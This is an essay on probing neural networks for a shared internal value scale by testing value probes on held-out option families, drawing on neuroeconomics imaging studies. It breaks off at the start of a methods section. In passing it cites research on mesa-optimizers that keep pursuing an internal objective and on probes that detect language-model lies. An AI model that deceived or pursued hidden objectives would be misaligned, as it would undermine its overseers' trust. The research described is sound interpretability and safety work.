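# Testing for a shared value scale in neural networks by moving a probe between kinds of options

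## What would it mean for a network to value different things on one scale?

A neural network that chooses among options may give each option a score and take the highest. Researchers want to know whether the network uses a single score for every kind of option or a separate rule of thumb for each kind. One test uses a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts how much the network values an option from the network's internal activity. Researchers train the probe on some kinds of option and then check whether it also scores a new kind correctly. Neuroscientists have argued over the same question about brains for about twenty years, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

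Suppose a language model, the sort of network behind a chatbot, receives a maths problem and a request for a short story, and is told to do only one. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave two models choices like this, drawn from a pool of 6,000 tasks ranging from mathematics and coding to fiction. Suppose the model picks the story, and still picks it when the experimenters swap the order of the tasks.

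A network that chooses to write a story rather than solve a maths problem may have computed a value for each in the same units and picked the larger. Or it might rank maths problems by how long the working will be and stories by how pleasant the subject is, with a separate rule that favours fiction whenever it is available. An observer who sees only the finished story cannot tell which happened.

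### Activations, directions and probes

A network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The network's activation at a given layer and position in the text is the list of numbers it computes there, which has thousands of entries in a large model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A feature such as furriness then corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the network represents the input as furry.

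The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that networks encode concepts as directions. Its strong form covers all concepts, and its weak form only some. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. So even if a network has a valuation of its options, we can't assume in advance that the valuation lies along a direction.

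A linear probe looks for such a direction. Its formula is

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. With x = (3, 1, 2), w = (2, −1, 0) and b = 1, the score is 6 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 6. Training consists of finding the w and b that bring the scores as close as possible to known targets. The weights w then mark out a direction, and any change in the activation at right angles to it leaves the score as it was.

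A value probe targets how good an option is to the network, rather than a descriptive feature such as the option's topic or length. Gilg and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ice cream, which a system may represent as good or as cold. Descriptive features often correlate with value, so a probe can predict value quite well by reading only coldness.

An option family is a set of options of one kind, such as maths tasks, foods or coloured objects in a maze. A shared scale is one internal quantity that measures the value of options from every family in the same units. An option-specific heuristic is a rule that ranks the options within one family using that family's features, and its output can't be compared with the output of another family's rule.

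Valuing different things on one scale requires their scores to be in the same units, which is more demanding than ranking options of each kind separately. Suppose a network scores maths problems from 1 to 10 by one rule and stories from 1 to 10 by another. If we doubled every story's score and added fifty, the network would still make the same choices between two stories and between two maths problems. Those choices therefore don't tell us how a story scored 6 compares with a maths problem scored 8. On a shared scale, the network would pick the maths problem, and changing only the story scores in this way would reverse that choice.

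### The common currency

Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, gave the best-known statement of the shared scale in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices. Economic theories had long treated people as if they placed the values of all rewards on a common scale. Levy and Glimcher proposed that a few brain areas encode value on such a scale, which they described as a neural common currency. According to Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, a common currency must be a single continuous dimension on which different kinds of options all have a place. It must be fine-grained enough to show how much better one option is than another, so a ranking alone does not qualify.

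Terminology varies somewhat. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues that the values of a taste and of warmth on the hand share a common scale but not a common currency, because a brain must also keep track of which reward it is pursuing. A shared scale in the sense used here is compatible with that, since a system can represent both an option's score and its identity.

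The main theoretical argument for a shared scale, which Sripada calls "How else?", is that without one a chooser needs a separate way of trading off every pair of goods, and must revise all of them when one good changes. The tasks of Gilg and colleagues fall under 14 topics, which makes 91 pairs of different topics. Even a rule for each pair would be too crude if the choice depended on which maths problem and which story were on offer. With a shared scale, the network scores each task once. This makes a shared scale an attractive design, but it does not prove that training produces one, because a network with billions of weights has room for a great many rules.

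Choosing between unlike options does not always require a common scale. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that someone choosing between an orange and a car need not assign a value to either: a thirsty person takes the orange, and a person with somewhere to go takes the car. They also cite the priority heuristic, in which the chooser compares options on one dimension at a time and stops once a dimension decides the choice. This heuristic reproduces many well-known patterns in human choices between gambles without computing an overall value.

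Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and deny that people have any universal scale. Their example is a university that must choose between two job candidates. One has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10; the other has 40 and 7. If citations bear only on research and ratings only on teaching, nothing determines whether a 22-point lead in citations outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching. The university has to decide on one criterion alone, or count the criteria on which each candidate is better. Either method would be easy to build into a network, which could then choose between a maths problem and a story without using a shared scale.

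### Why a system that searches needs comparable scores

The difference bears on whether a trained network runs its own search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Such a system compares candidates and keeps the best. If one plan leads to food and another to shelter, and two unrelated rules score them, their scores can't be compared, so neither plan can be called the best.

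A conventional chess program is a clear example of valuing options on one scale. It generates a tree of possible positions, assigns each a value by a fixed method, and selects the move that leads to the best one. In *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, Spurrett (2014) treats this as enough to give the program a common currency. He contrasts it with a giant sea slug that eats almost any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other slugs, but doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them. A hormone released during laying stops its mouth from moving, so the slug seems to rank its offspring above a meal even though no part of it weighs eggs against food.

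Trained networks could resemble either. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a companion text to the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, contrasts a network of highly tuned heuristics with one that has learned to optimize. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents suggestive evidence of search inside a network trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

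Search does not always require a shared scale, though. A Sokoban planner compares only plans for pushing boxes, so an evaluator for that one family is enough. A search over unlike candidates does require scores that are comparable across them, but a network can have such scores without searching. The language model with the maths problem and the story was given both candidates in its prompt, so it did not have to generate any. To pick the best item from a list, a system needs only a ranking that holds across families. It also needs magnitudes when plans have mixed results, such as a large gain with some loss or a one-in-two chance of success, because the evaluator must then add and weigh the possible results.

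Whether a network optimizes or follows a bundle of heuristics matters in practice when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Hubinger and colleagues expect a network that optimizes to keep pursuing its internal objective when circumstances change, because it computes its behaviour from that objective. With a bundle of heuristics, we have no comparable basis for predicting how the network will respond to an option that none of its rules was shaped for.

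### Why consistent choices do not settle the matter

Williams (2026) uses Sripada's distinction between two kinds of currency claim in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models. An axiomatic currency summarises an agent's choices. If the agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, a theorist can describe it as if it maximised some quantity, without claiming anything about its internal workings. A mechanistic currency is a quantity that the system itself represents, and an option's position on that scale helps to cause the decision.

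Suppose two networks choose between pairs of options drawn from a funny story, a sad story, an easy maths problem and a hard one. Network A gives these options scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and picks the one with the higher score. Network B follows three rules instead. It picks a story over a maths problem, the funnier of two stories, and the easier of two maths problems. The networks make the same choice in all six possible pairs, so A's scores also describe B's choices, even though B never computes them.

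Numbers that reproduce the choices also exist for any finite list of options, as long as the choices are complete and never run in a circle. Gilg and colleagues obtain such numbers, called fitted utilities, by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. By themselves, these utilities are a summary of the choices in the axiomatic sense. Longer lists of options help less than one might hope, because B's rules cover a million stories as easily as two. Hayden and Niv cite the economist Milton Friedman's example of a skilled billiards player who makes shots as if he had mastered Euclidean geometry, though he may know none.

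Inconsistent choices don't settle whether there is a common scale either. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who has the better work ethic. Add a third candidate, S, who closely resembles A, and A loses much of his support while B keeps most of hers. Walasek and Brown think such context effects are hard to reconcile with a common currency, which should keep the trade-off between personality and work ethic fixed. Sripada replies that this objection applies only to the axiomatic version of the idea. In one model he describes, attention wanders between attributes while value for each candidate accumulates with some noise. B gains when attention is on work ethic, while A and S both gain when it is on personality and roughly split the resulting wins. The model compares all three candidates on a single dimension, yet it produces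 choices that no fixed utility function fits.

Sripada's reply seems right, but if a mechanistic currency is compatible with both orderly and disorderly choices, behaviour can do little to confirm or refute it. The evidence then has to come from inside the system.

### When the currency does its work

Where to look for a shared scale inside a network depends on when the network uses it. Williams reports a further distinction of Sripada's, between a decision-phase currency, which guides the current choice, and a learning-phase currency, which updates stored values or habits for later choices. Someone who books one restaurant over another because the thought of it feels better is using value in the decision phase. If the meal is bad and makes them less likely to return, they have used value in the learning phase.

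Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, illustrates the difference. In policy-gradient methods, each action has a weight that sets how often the system performs it. After each round, the algorithm raises or lowers the weights according to the reward that followed. A player trained this way at rock, paper, scissors ends up with a weight of one third on each move. Hayden and Niv argue that such weights are tendencies to act and cannot also serve as values. Sripada answers that the reward total used to adjust the weights is a common currency, since it adds up rewards of every kind and measures how much better one setting of the weights is than another.

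Both can be right about brains, but in a trained network the reward total may belong to the training procedure and have no counterpart in the network. Williams makes this point about a language model that other researchers had trained on a maze, noting that the reward was external to the model and altered its weights directly, with no need for an internal representation of reward. A single currency can therefore shape all of a system's habits during training even if the system contains no trace of one when it chooses. A value probe that reads activations just before a choice tests for a currency used in the decision phase.

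A probe that predicts which maths problems a network prefers may be detecting only the length of the working, so success within one family of options is weak evidence that the probe has found value. Separate probes for separate families would not show that the network has separate systems for valuing them either. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, observe that quantities researchers decode one at a time may be different views of a single underlying representation. The held-out-family test addresses both problems by training a value probe on some option families and scoring it on a family left out of training.

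## What do a shared scale and separate heuristics predict for a probe?

If a network scores every option on one scale, a value probe trained on food options should also score money options correctly, provided it has found that scale. If the network instead has one rule for food and another for money, the probe's scores for money options should be unrelated to how the network values them. Both predictions depend on further assumptions, so an unexpected result may mean only that one of those assumptions is wrong.

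### The two arguments

The argument from a shared scale has three premises:

1. The network has a shared scale.
2. The scale is linearly readable where the probe reads, so that a single direction carries it for every family.
3. The probe puts its weight on that direction, and not on a stand-in that merely goes with value in the training families.

It follows that the probe will correctly score options from a family it never saw. The argument from separate heuristics runs in parallel:

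1. The network has an option-specific heuristic for each family.
2. The quantities that these rules use lie along different directions.
3. No other feature within the probe's reach goes with value both in the training families and in the unseen one.

It follows that the probe's scores in the unseen family will have nothing to do with value there.

A failed prediction shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates the general point with medical diagnosis, where a blood count is evidence for or against a disorder only when combined with claims about how the disorder affects blood. If a probe trained on food fails on money, the network may have no shared scale, it may have one that is not linear at that layer, or the probe may have learned something else. If the probe succeeds, the network may still lack a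 shared scale, because two unrelated rules may happen to rely on the same feature.

### A network with three numbers

A made-up network shows how much it matters whether the probe finds the shared scale. In this network, an option of value v has the activation (v, v, 0) if it is food and (v, 0, v) if it is money. The first entry is a shared scale, since it equals v in both families. The second could represent sweetness, which in this network rises exactly in step with a food's value, and the third could represent the number of coins.

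On food, a probe with weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) and a constant of zero gives the score w₁v + w₂v. This equals v whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, whatever w₃ is. Infinitely many probes therefore fit the food options perfectly, and they disagree about money:

| Probe weights | Sum of squared weights | Score of food worth 3 | Score of money worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (½, ½, 0) | ½ | 3 | 2 |
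| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (−1, 2, 0) | 5 | 3 | −4 |

Researchers often choose among such probes by ridge regression, as Gilg and colleagues did. This method penalises the sum of the squared weights. If several solutions fit the data equally well, shrinking the penalty towards zero leads to the one with the smallest sum, as *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) notes. Here that solution is (½, ½, 0). Training on food options alone cannot distinguish the shared scale from sweetness, so it splits the weight evenly between them.

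This probe scores food options at their full value and money options at half their value. It ranks options correctly within each family, because halving preserves the order of the money options. But it scores money worth 4 at 2 and food worth 3 at 3, so it ranks the food higher, although the network would choose the money. If the values in both families are spread evenly between zero and the same maximum, the probe ranks a quarter of all food–money pairs incorrectly.

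In a network with separate heuristics, food could have the activation (0, v, 0) and money (0, 0, v), where v is only an option's rating under its own family's rule. The smallest-norm probe trained on food is (0, 1, 0). It gives every money option a score of zero, so it can't rank them.

Training the probe on more families improves its transfer to unseen ones in the network with a shared scale. Suppose each new family has its own extra entry, as food has sweetness. The smallest-norm probe trained on food and money is then (⅔, ⅓, ⅓), with zero weight on the entry for any unseen family, so it scores a third family at two thirds of its value. With k training families the fraction is k/(k + 1), which reaches nine tenths at nine families. The shared entry gets more weight because it helps predict value in every family, whereas sweetness helps only with food.

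In the network with heuristics, a probe trained on food and money together is (0, 1, 1). It scores both families correctly by adding two unrelated quantities, and it still gives zero to every option in a third family. Good performance on several families is therefore not evidence of a shared scale if the probe was trained on all of them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, raise the same possibility about truth. They trained a probe on many kinds of true and false statements together, and it did well on every kind. But pushing a model's activations along a general direction found by such joint training did not make the model more truthful. They suggest that these general directions may be sums of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model outputs.

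The factor of one half in the toy network comes from the overlap between the families. Food options lie along the direction (1, 1, 0) and money options along (1, 0, 1), and the cosine between these directions is ½. Because the directions have the same length, the cosine is also the fraction of a money option's value that the food probe recovers. Plain cosines are a poorer guide in real networks, where activations vary much more along some directions than others. Ying and colleagues found that the plain cosine between two truth probes accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on another. Weighting the cosine by how much the test activations varied raised this to 98 per cent.

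Partial overlap can help a system keep track of which value belongs to which option. Suppose the toy network adds the activations for food worth 3 and money worth 4. The sum is (7, 3, 4), and the last two entries show that the money is worth more. With only the shared entry, the sum would be 7, which could equally come from food worth 4 and money worth 3. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, recorded from five brain areas in monkeys choosing between an offer on the left and one on the right. In four of the areas, the directions for left and right value partly overlapped. Their theory implies that pulling the directions apart reduces mix-ups between the two offers but makes a decoder trained on one side worse on the other. Imperfect transfer may therefore reflect a shared scale stored in a way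 that helps keep the options distinct.

### Three grades of transfer

Suppose the food probe gives a money option of value v the score m·v + c. Transfer then has three levels, each stricter than the last.

*Ranking within a family* requires only that m is positive. *Equal units* requires that m is 1, so that a two-point gap means as much for money as for food. *Ranking across families* also requires that c is zero, at least when the options are close in value. If every money option scored v + 3, for example because the probe responded to some fixed feature of money options, the units would be right, but money worth 1 would score 4 and rank above food worth 3.

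Correct ranking within a new family is the weakest evidence of a shared scale, because a shared scale should also rank options from different families against each other. Two separate heuristics that both favour smaller options, such as small portions or short tasks, would produce the same result. To rank mixed pairs, with one option from each family, the heuristics would also have to value differences in size consistently across the families, and there is no reason to expect this of separate rules. Mixed pairs test for a shared scale only if the families overlap in value. If the network prefers every money option to every food option, a probe can rank all the mixed pairs correctly by giving money options a high constant score.

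The usual summary statistics can hide the difference between the grades. A correlation between scores and values within the money family stays the same if we halve all the scores or add 3 to them, so it can be perfect even when the units are wrong. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, discuss a similar problem in brain imaging, where researchers train a classifier in one context and often treat above-chance accuracy in another as a sign that the brain's code is the same in both. Soto and Narasiwodeyar point out that this rules out only a code that changes completely, and they recommend also testing whether anything differs between the contexts, preferably with the classifier's underlying scores as well as its accuracy. In the toy network, accuracy within money is perfect, and only the scores show that every option has lost half its value.

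### Success without a scale, and a scale without success

A probe can transfer even without a shared scale. Suppose a network ranks stories by how little violence they contain and chemistry questions by how little danger the answer would pose. If both rules use the same internal representation of harmfulness, a probe trained on stories will learn to score harmless options highly, and it will also rank the chemistry questions correctly. But that representation only describes the options, and it would stay the same if the network came to prefer dangerous questions.

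The stand-in can be even more superficial. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception in language models, reports that a probe trained to tell lies from honest answers about geography also separated them perfectly in science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Changing the subject tested whether the probe relied on knowledge specific to geography, but not whether it relied on the template.

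Transfer can also fail when there is a shared scale, for example because the probe relies on a feature of the training family instead. The probe (0, 1, 0) in the table depends only on sweetness. It fits every food perfectly, so the food data can't reveal the mistake. But it gives all money options the same score, exactly as in the network with heuristics, even though the shared scale is in the first entry.

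Another way is for the scale to be nonlinear. Suppose a network stores the value of food as v and the value of money as −v in the same entry, and always chooses the option furthest from zero. Distance from zero is then a shared scale, since it orders mixed pairs and has the same units throughout, but a linear probe trained on food will rank the money options backwards. Something like this reversal occurs in brains, though for position rather than value. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a classifier to read from hippocampal activity whether a player's own position was on the left or the right of a screen. The classifier scored 0.32 on prey that the player had not chosen to chase, where guessing would give 0.5. Unlike scores at chance, scores reliably below chance suggest that the two codes are related.

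A probe can also miss a shared scale if it is applied to too early a layer. In the network with heuristics, the second and third entries sum to v for both food and money. If the two rules happen to use the same units and a later layer adds those entries, the network has a shared scale from that layer on, but a food probe applied to the earlier layer would not detect it.

### Between one scale and many

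Real networks may well fall between the two extremes, and three intermediate possibilities matter for reading a result.

A network may order the options in every family along one direction but use different units for each family. Suppose food has the activation (v, 0, 0) and money has (v/2, 0, 0). A probe trained on food will score money at half its value, as it did in the network with a shared scale, so this result alone can't distinguish the two networks. Training a probe on both families can, because the weights (⅔, ⅓, ⅓) fit both families in the network with a shared scale, while here food requires a first weight of 1 and money requires 2. To choose consistently between food and money, this network would have to double its money scores at a later stage.

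A network may also have several overlapping scales. For example, it might track how pleasant and how useful each option is. The value of food might be 80 per cent pleasantness and 20 per cent usefulness, with the proportions reversed for money. A probe trained on food will then rank money options mostly by pleasantness. If the two qualities vary independently and by equal amounts, its scores for money will correlate at about 0.47 with the true values. Unlike a difference in units, this mixture makes the probe misrank options even among the money options alone.

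Finally, a scale may cover only some families. Walasek and Brown propose something similar for people, who they think can compare options only by reference to "covering values" that depend on their current goals, motivations or states. A hungry person might have a scale that covers bread and soup but not books. For a network, this predicts clusters of families, with good transfer within each cluster and little between them. A probe tested on a single held-out family could then transfer well or poorly, depending on whether its training included families from the same cluster.

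Ying and colleagues show that all these arrangements can coexist for truth. They first removed the directions in a model's activations that separated true from false in every kind of statement, along with others shared by several kinds. They still found directions that worked well for one kind and were close to chance on the rest. In another experiment, they erased whatever predicted truth for one kind of statement and retrained their probes, which then transferred to some of the other kinds but not all. They argue that a model may have a general direction even when probes transfer poorly, and specific directions even when probes transfer well. They suggest that the same may hold for concepts such as sentiment, but their experiments concern truth, and value could be organised differently.

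### How far a result should move us

Neither result is conclusive, so we should compare how likely the observed result is under each hypothesis. The ratio of these two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence, according to the law of likelihood set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*. Multiplying our prior odds by this ratio gives the odds we should hold after seeing the result.

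The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose a shared scale, if it exists, has a 0.8 probability of being linearly readable, and the probe then has a 0.75 probability of finding it well enough to rank an unseen family. Ignoring other routes to success, the probability of ranking that family correctly is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Under separate heuristics, suppose there is a 0.2 probability that some other common feature lets the probe rank the family correctly. Ranking mixed pairs is harder in both cases, so suppose the probability of success is 0.3 with a shared scale and 0.03 with separate heuristics. The last column shows the probability that someone who began at 50 per cent would assign to a shared scale after each result.

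| Result of the test | Probability if shared scale | Probability if separate heuristics | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a shared scale afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the unseen family | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| Does not rank the unseen family | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Ranks mixed pairs | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 91% |
| Does not rank mixed pairs | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 42% |

On these figures, success with mixed pairs is much stronger evidence for a shared scale than success within a family. Failure with mixed pairs is weaker evidence against a scale than failure within a family, because a probe can easily miss the right units even when the scale exists, as happened in the toy network. Controls make a success stronger evidence by making it less likely without a scale. If comparison with a text-encoder baseline cut the probability of ranking the unseen family without a scale from 0.2 to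 0.05, that success would have a likelihood ratio of 12.

The probabilities are hard to estimate because "separate heuristics" is a composite hypothesis. It includes networks whose rules all depend on harmfulness, where transfer is almost certain, and networks whose rules have nothing in common, where transfer would happen only by chance. Any single figure depends on how much weight each sort of network gets. Intermediate hypotheses add another difficulty. A scale that covers only the families in the experiment predicts successful transfer as well as one that covers every family, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1.

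Repeating the test on a second unseen family does not always add much evidence. If the two successes were independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 3 × 3 = 9. But if harmfulness explains the first success, it will probably also produce the second, whose ratio is then barely above 1. A second family adds far more evidence when all its options are equally harmless, because a probe can't use harmfulness to rank them.

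## How has the same test been used on brains?

By 2013, neuroscientists were running a version of the held-out-family test. A person lies in a scanner and evaluates options while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which reflects the activity of nearby neurons about five seconds earlier. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes roughly three millimetres wide, and records one number for each. This list of numbers corresponds to the activation in a network. Researchers train a classifier, a probe with two or a few possible outputs, to distinguish high-value from low-value options of one kind, such as food, and then test it on another kind, such as money. Most of this work concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which lies low on the midline at the front of the brain.

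### Why overlap was not enough

Earlier studies had found that activity in the vmPFC rises with the value of food, money, consumer goods and social rewards. A shared scale would explain this, but so would separate codes in the same place. For example, in a region of two voxels, valuable food might raise the first voxel by 2 and leave the second unchanged, while valuable money does the reverse. The region's average rises by 1 either way, so an analysis of averages would show the same response to both. A classifier trained on food would put all its weight on the first voxel, so it couldn't rank the money options by value.

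Transfer between categories therefore rules out more explanations than overlap does, but it can't rule out separate neurons within a voxel. If separate neurons for food and money were mixed evenly inside every voxel, each voxel would respond to both rewards, and the classifier would transfer even though no neuron responded to both.

### The first transfers

Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, single out two experiments as stronger evidence than overlap for a common currency. Researchers in Dublin and California published the first in 2013. They scanned 13 people who bid up to four euros for an 80 per cent chance of getting a snack, a sum of money, or a consumer item such as a book or DVD. A random draw set the price, and participants bought only if their bid was at least that high. Since the bid could not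 change the price, the best strategy was to bid what the offer was worth to them.

Before training the classifier, the researchers subtracted the smooth rise and fall in activity with value that earlier studies had relied on, leaving only the finer pattern across voxels. This also weakens the worry about mixed neurons, because two separate populations are unlikely to be spread evenly enough to leave the same fine pattern. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the classifier beat chance for all six combinations of training and test category. The researchers reported a t-score of 2.40, a modest effect for 13 people. The t-score measures how reliably accuracy exceeded 50 per cent across participants, not how high accuracy was.

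The classifier might also have learned to detect button presses rather than value, because participants pressed a button for every bid except zero. When the researchers removed the zero bids, the effect was still there but was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of brain locations searched. The effect also appeared in older data from a task in which people responded on every trial.

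In the second experiment, described in *Value signals in the prefrontal cortex predict individual preferences across reward categories*, Gross, Woelbert and colleagues (2014) had participants imagine the pleasure they would get from snacks and from activities such as going out for drinks, daydreaming or doing sports. Classifiers trained on prefrontal activity for either category reliably predicted preferences in the other. The researchers could also predict preferences across participants, which they took as a sign that the scale is comparable between people.

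The Dublin result is narrower than the phrase "common currency" suggests. The researchers split the items in each category into high and low value at that category's median, because food attracted lower bids than the other goods and a classifier could otherwise have guessed an item's value from its category. But this means a two-euro bid may count as high for food and low for books. Success therefore shows only that the classifier ranks items within a new category, not across categories.

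### What the 59 per cent measures

In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) kept the options the same and changed how people learned about them. Their 26 participants chose between a sure 10 shekels and a lottery, such as a 45 per cent chance of 50 shekels. The lottery appeared as text on some trials, and a recorded voice read it out on others. Participants' attitudes to risk were almost identical in the two conditions, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers trained a classifier to tell high-value from low-value lotteries from brain activity on text trials, tested it on spoken ones, and then did the reverse. Accuracy averaged 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

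That average is inflated because it covers only voxels that passed a significance test. If no voxel carried information about value, and scores varied by chance around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points, one voxel in twenty would score above 56.6 per cent, and those voxels would average about 58. A search of the whole brain gave between 58.7 and 59.2 per cent in all eight regions that survived the threshold, including the cerebellum and the thalamus. These figures may be so similar mainly because of the threshold.

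The agreement between people is better evidence. If the threshold works as intended, a given voxel would be significant by chance in one or two of the 26 participants. In the best part of the vmPFC, 85 per cent of participants showed a significant result. The vmPFC clearly represents something common to seen and heard lotteries, but it need not be value. The same sums of money appeared in both conditions, so a representation of large numbers would transfer too. Each participant also used the same button for "lottery" throughout, and people choose good lotteries more often, so the classifier could have picked up a planned button press.

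### Adding punishments

All these experiments offered only rewards, so the classifiers may have learned salience instead of value. Salience is how important an option is, whether good or bad, and it affects attention and arousal. It rises with value among rewards, since winning $100 is both better and more important than winning $1, but it rises as value falls among punishments. A classifier that had learned salience from snacks would therefore also work on monetary gains, but it would rank larger losses above smaller ones.

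Zhang and colleagues separated value from salience by scanning 18 people who saw cues for monetary gains, monetary losses, pleasant faces and electric shocks to the ankle. Participants rated each cue from 1 to 9. The researchers used the rating as the cue's value and the squared distance from the neutral point, 5, as its salience. Cues rated 1 or 9 thus have a salience of 16, and cues rated 3 or 7 have a salience of 4.

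Average activity in the vmPFC rose with value and showed no significant effect of salience. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deeper region that also responds to reward, tracked both. Activity in the anterior insula followed the U-shaped curve of salience. The review *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes an earlier experiment with liked and disliked foods that had similar results, with value tracked in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, salience in the insula and a mixture of the two in the ventral striatum.

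This makes salience an unlikely explanation for the average signal in the vmPFC. The evidence against salience is weaker for the classifiers, because Zhang and colleagues did not train on one category and test on another. When they split the vmPFC activity into its main components, the first was close to the region's average and followed value alone, while another followed both value and category. The Dublin researchers removed the smooth value signal before training, so their classifier relied on the finer patterns. Nobody has shown that those patterns would rank losses and shocks correctly.

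### General and specific codes in the same brain

The 2013 experiment also found areas where a classifier could read value within one category but not across categories. These areas were in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes. The area for food was towards the back, and the area for consumer items was further forward. It found no such area for money. One possible reason is that money gets its value from what it can buy, so the brain has only a general value for it.

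*Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (Dang, Antono and colleagues, 2024) found a similar division between sight and sound. The 20 participants chose between two tones of different pitch, two checkerboards of different colours, or one of each. The options' reward rates changed, so participants had to keep revising their estimates from recent rewards. This is a stronger design than fixed lotteries because the value of a red checkerboard, for example, changes over time, so its appearance can't stand in for its value.

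Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) tracked the value of both sounds and sights. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the area that tracked the value of sounds was about two centimetres from the area that tracked the value of sights. The researchers then trained classifiers to sort values into four levels. In both regions, a classifier trained on one tone also worked on the other tone, and a classifier trained on one colour also worked on the other colour. Classifiers trained on sights worked on sounds, and vice versa, only in the vmPFC.

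The evidence for separate codes is the weaker part of this result. The classifier analysis was exploratory, and the classifier may have failed to transfer in the orbitofrontal cortex because the signal was weak. In a check on independent data, the two orbitofrontal areas differed significantly in which sense they favoured, but neither area's preference was significant on its own.

A control task raises a doubt about the vmPFC as well. Participants saw and heard the same options but followed an instruction to keep or switch their previous choice. The orbitofrontal activity disappeared, while the vmPFC remained active. Dang and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC represents the final choice whether or not value determined it. The control measured average activity, not the pattern that transferred, but a classifier that detects the upcoming choice would also carry over from tones to colours.

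### The case against a neural common currency

That possibility fits Hayden and Niv's view that the brain may learn tendencies to act instead of values. The tendency to choose an option will correlate with its value in almost any experiment, so neurons whose activity rises with value need not represent value. Hayden and Niv question whether the brain has a value scale with meaningful distances, and a classifier that only separates high from low could succeed without such a scale. Dang and colleagues used four levels, but even these test little more than whether the levels are in order.

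One reply is that value signals appear even when nobody is choosing. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study only rated cues, and those in Gross and colleagues' study only imagined pleasures. This counts against the idea that the vmPFC merely prepares a choice, but it doesn't establish that the same signal decides between options. Asking for a rating may also prompt the brain to compute a value it otherwise wouldn't.

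Walasek and Brown's incomparability argument raises a different problem, because the experimental task supplies a covering value. Someone who must bid in euros for both a snack and a DVD has to put them on one scale, whether or not they would do so in a shop. Successful transfer may then reflect a scale that the brain built for the auction.

*How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* offers a partial answer by varying the goal. People can judge whether a wooden chair is better for burning than a metal chair is for anchoring something, which requires comparing goals as well as objects. The study reports that the vmPFC encodes usefulness in a common currency. If so, the scale is not tied to a single goal. Walasek and Brown could still answer that "usefulness" is just a broader covering value, which the experimenters again chose. Sripada's reply about inconsistent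 choices doesn't address this objection, because it shows only that a scale could exist.

The imaging evidence makes it likely that the vmPFC has a common code across the rewards and tasks researchers have tried. It does not show that one scale covers everything a person might choose between, or that its units are the same for each kind of reward.

### What carries over to networks

A test on an artificial network should include bad options as well as good ones. Bad options might be tasks that a language model consistently avoids, or objects that reduce a maze agent's reward. A probe trained only on attractive options could have learned how strongly the network reacts to them instead of how much it values them. On a family of options that runs from very bad through neutral to very good, a probe for reaction strength would give high scores at both ends, while a value probe's scores would rise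 steadily.

We should also expect to find general and specific codes side by side, as in the toy network with a shared scale, and the result may depend on where the probe reads. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex alone would have suggested separate values for sight and sound, while recordings from the vmPFC alone would have suggested a single scale, even though the same people were doing the same task. A probe confined to one layer of a network could mislead in the same way.

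## How should a transfer test be built?

A network is easier to test than a brain because researchers can show it thousands of options, repeat any choice, and read its activations exactly. The test has five steps: choose the families of options, give every option a value, fit a probe with whole families left out, score its predictions, and run controls for other ways the probe could succeed. A mistake at any step can produce a high score when the network has no shared scale, or a low score when it has one.

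### Choosing the families

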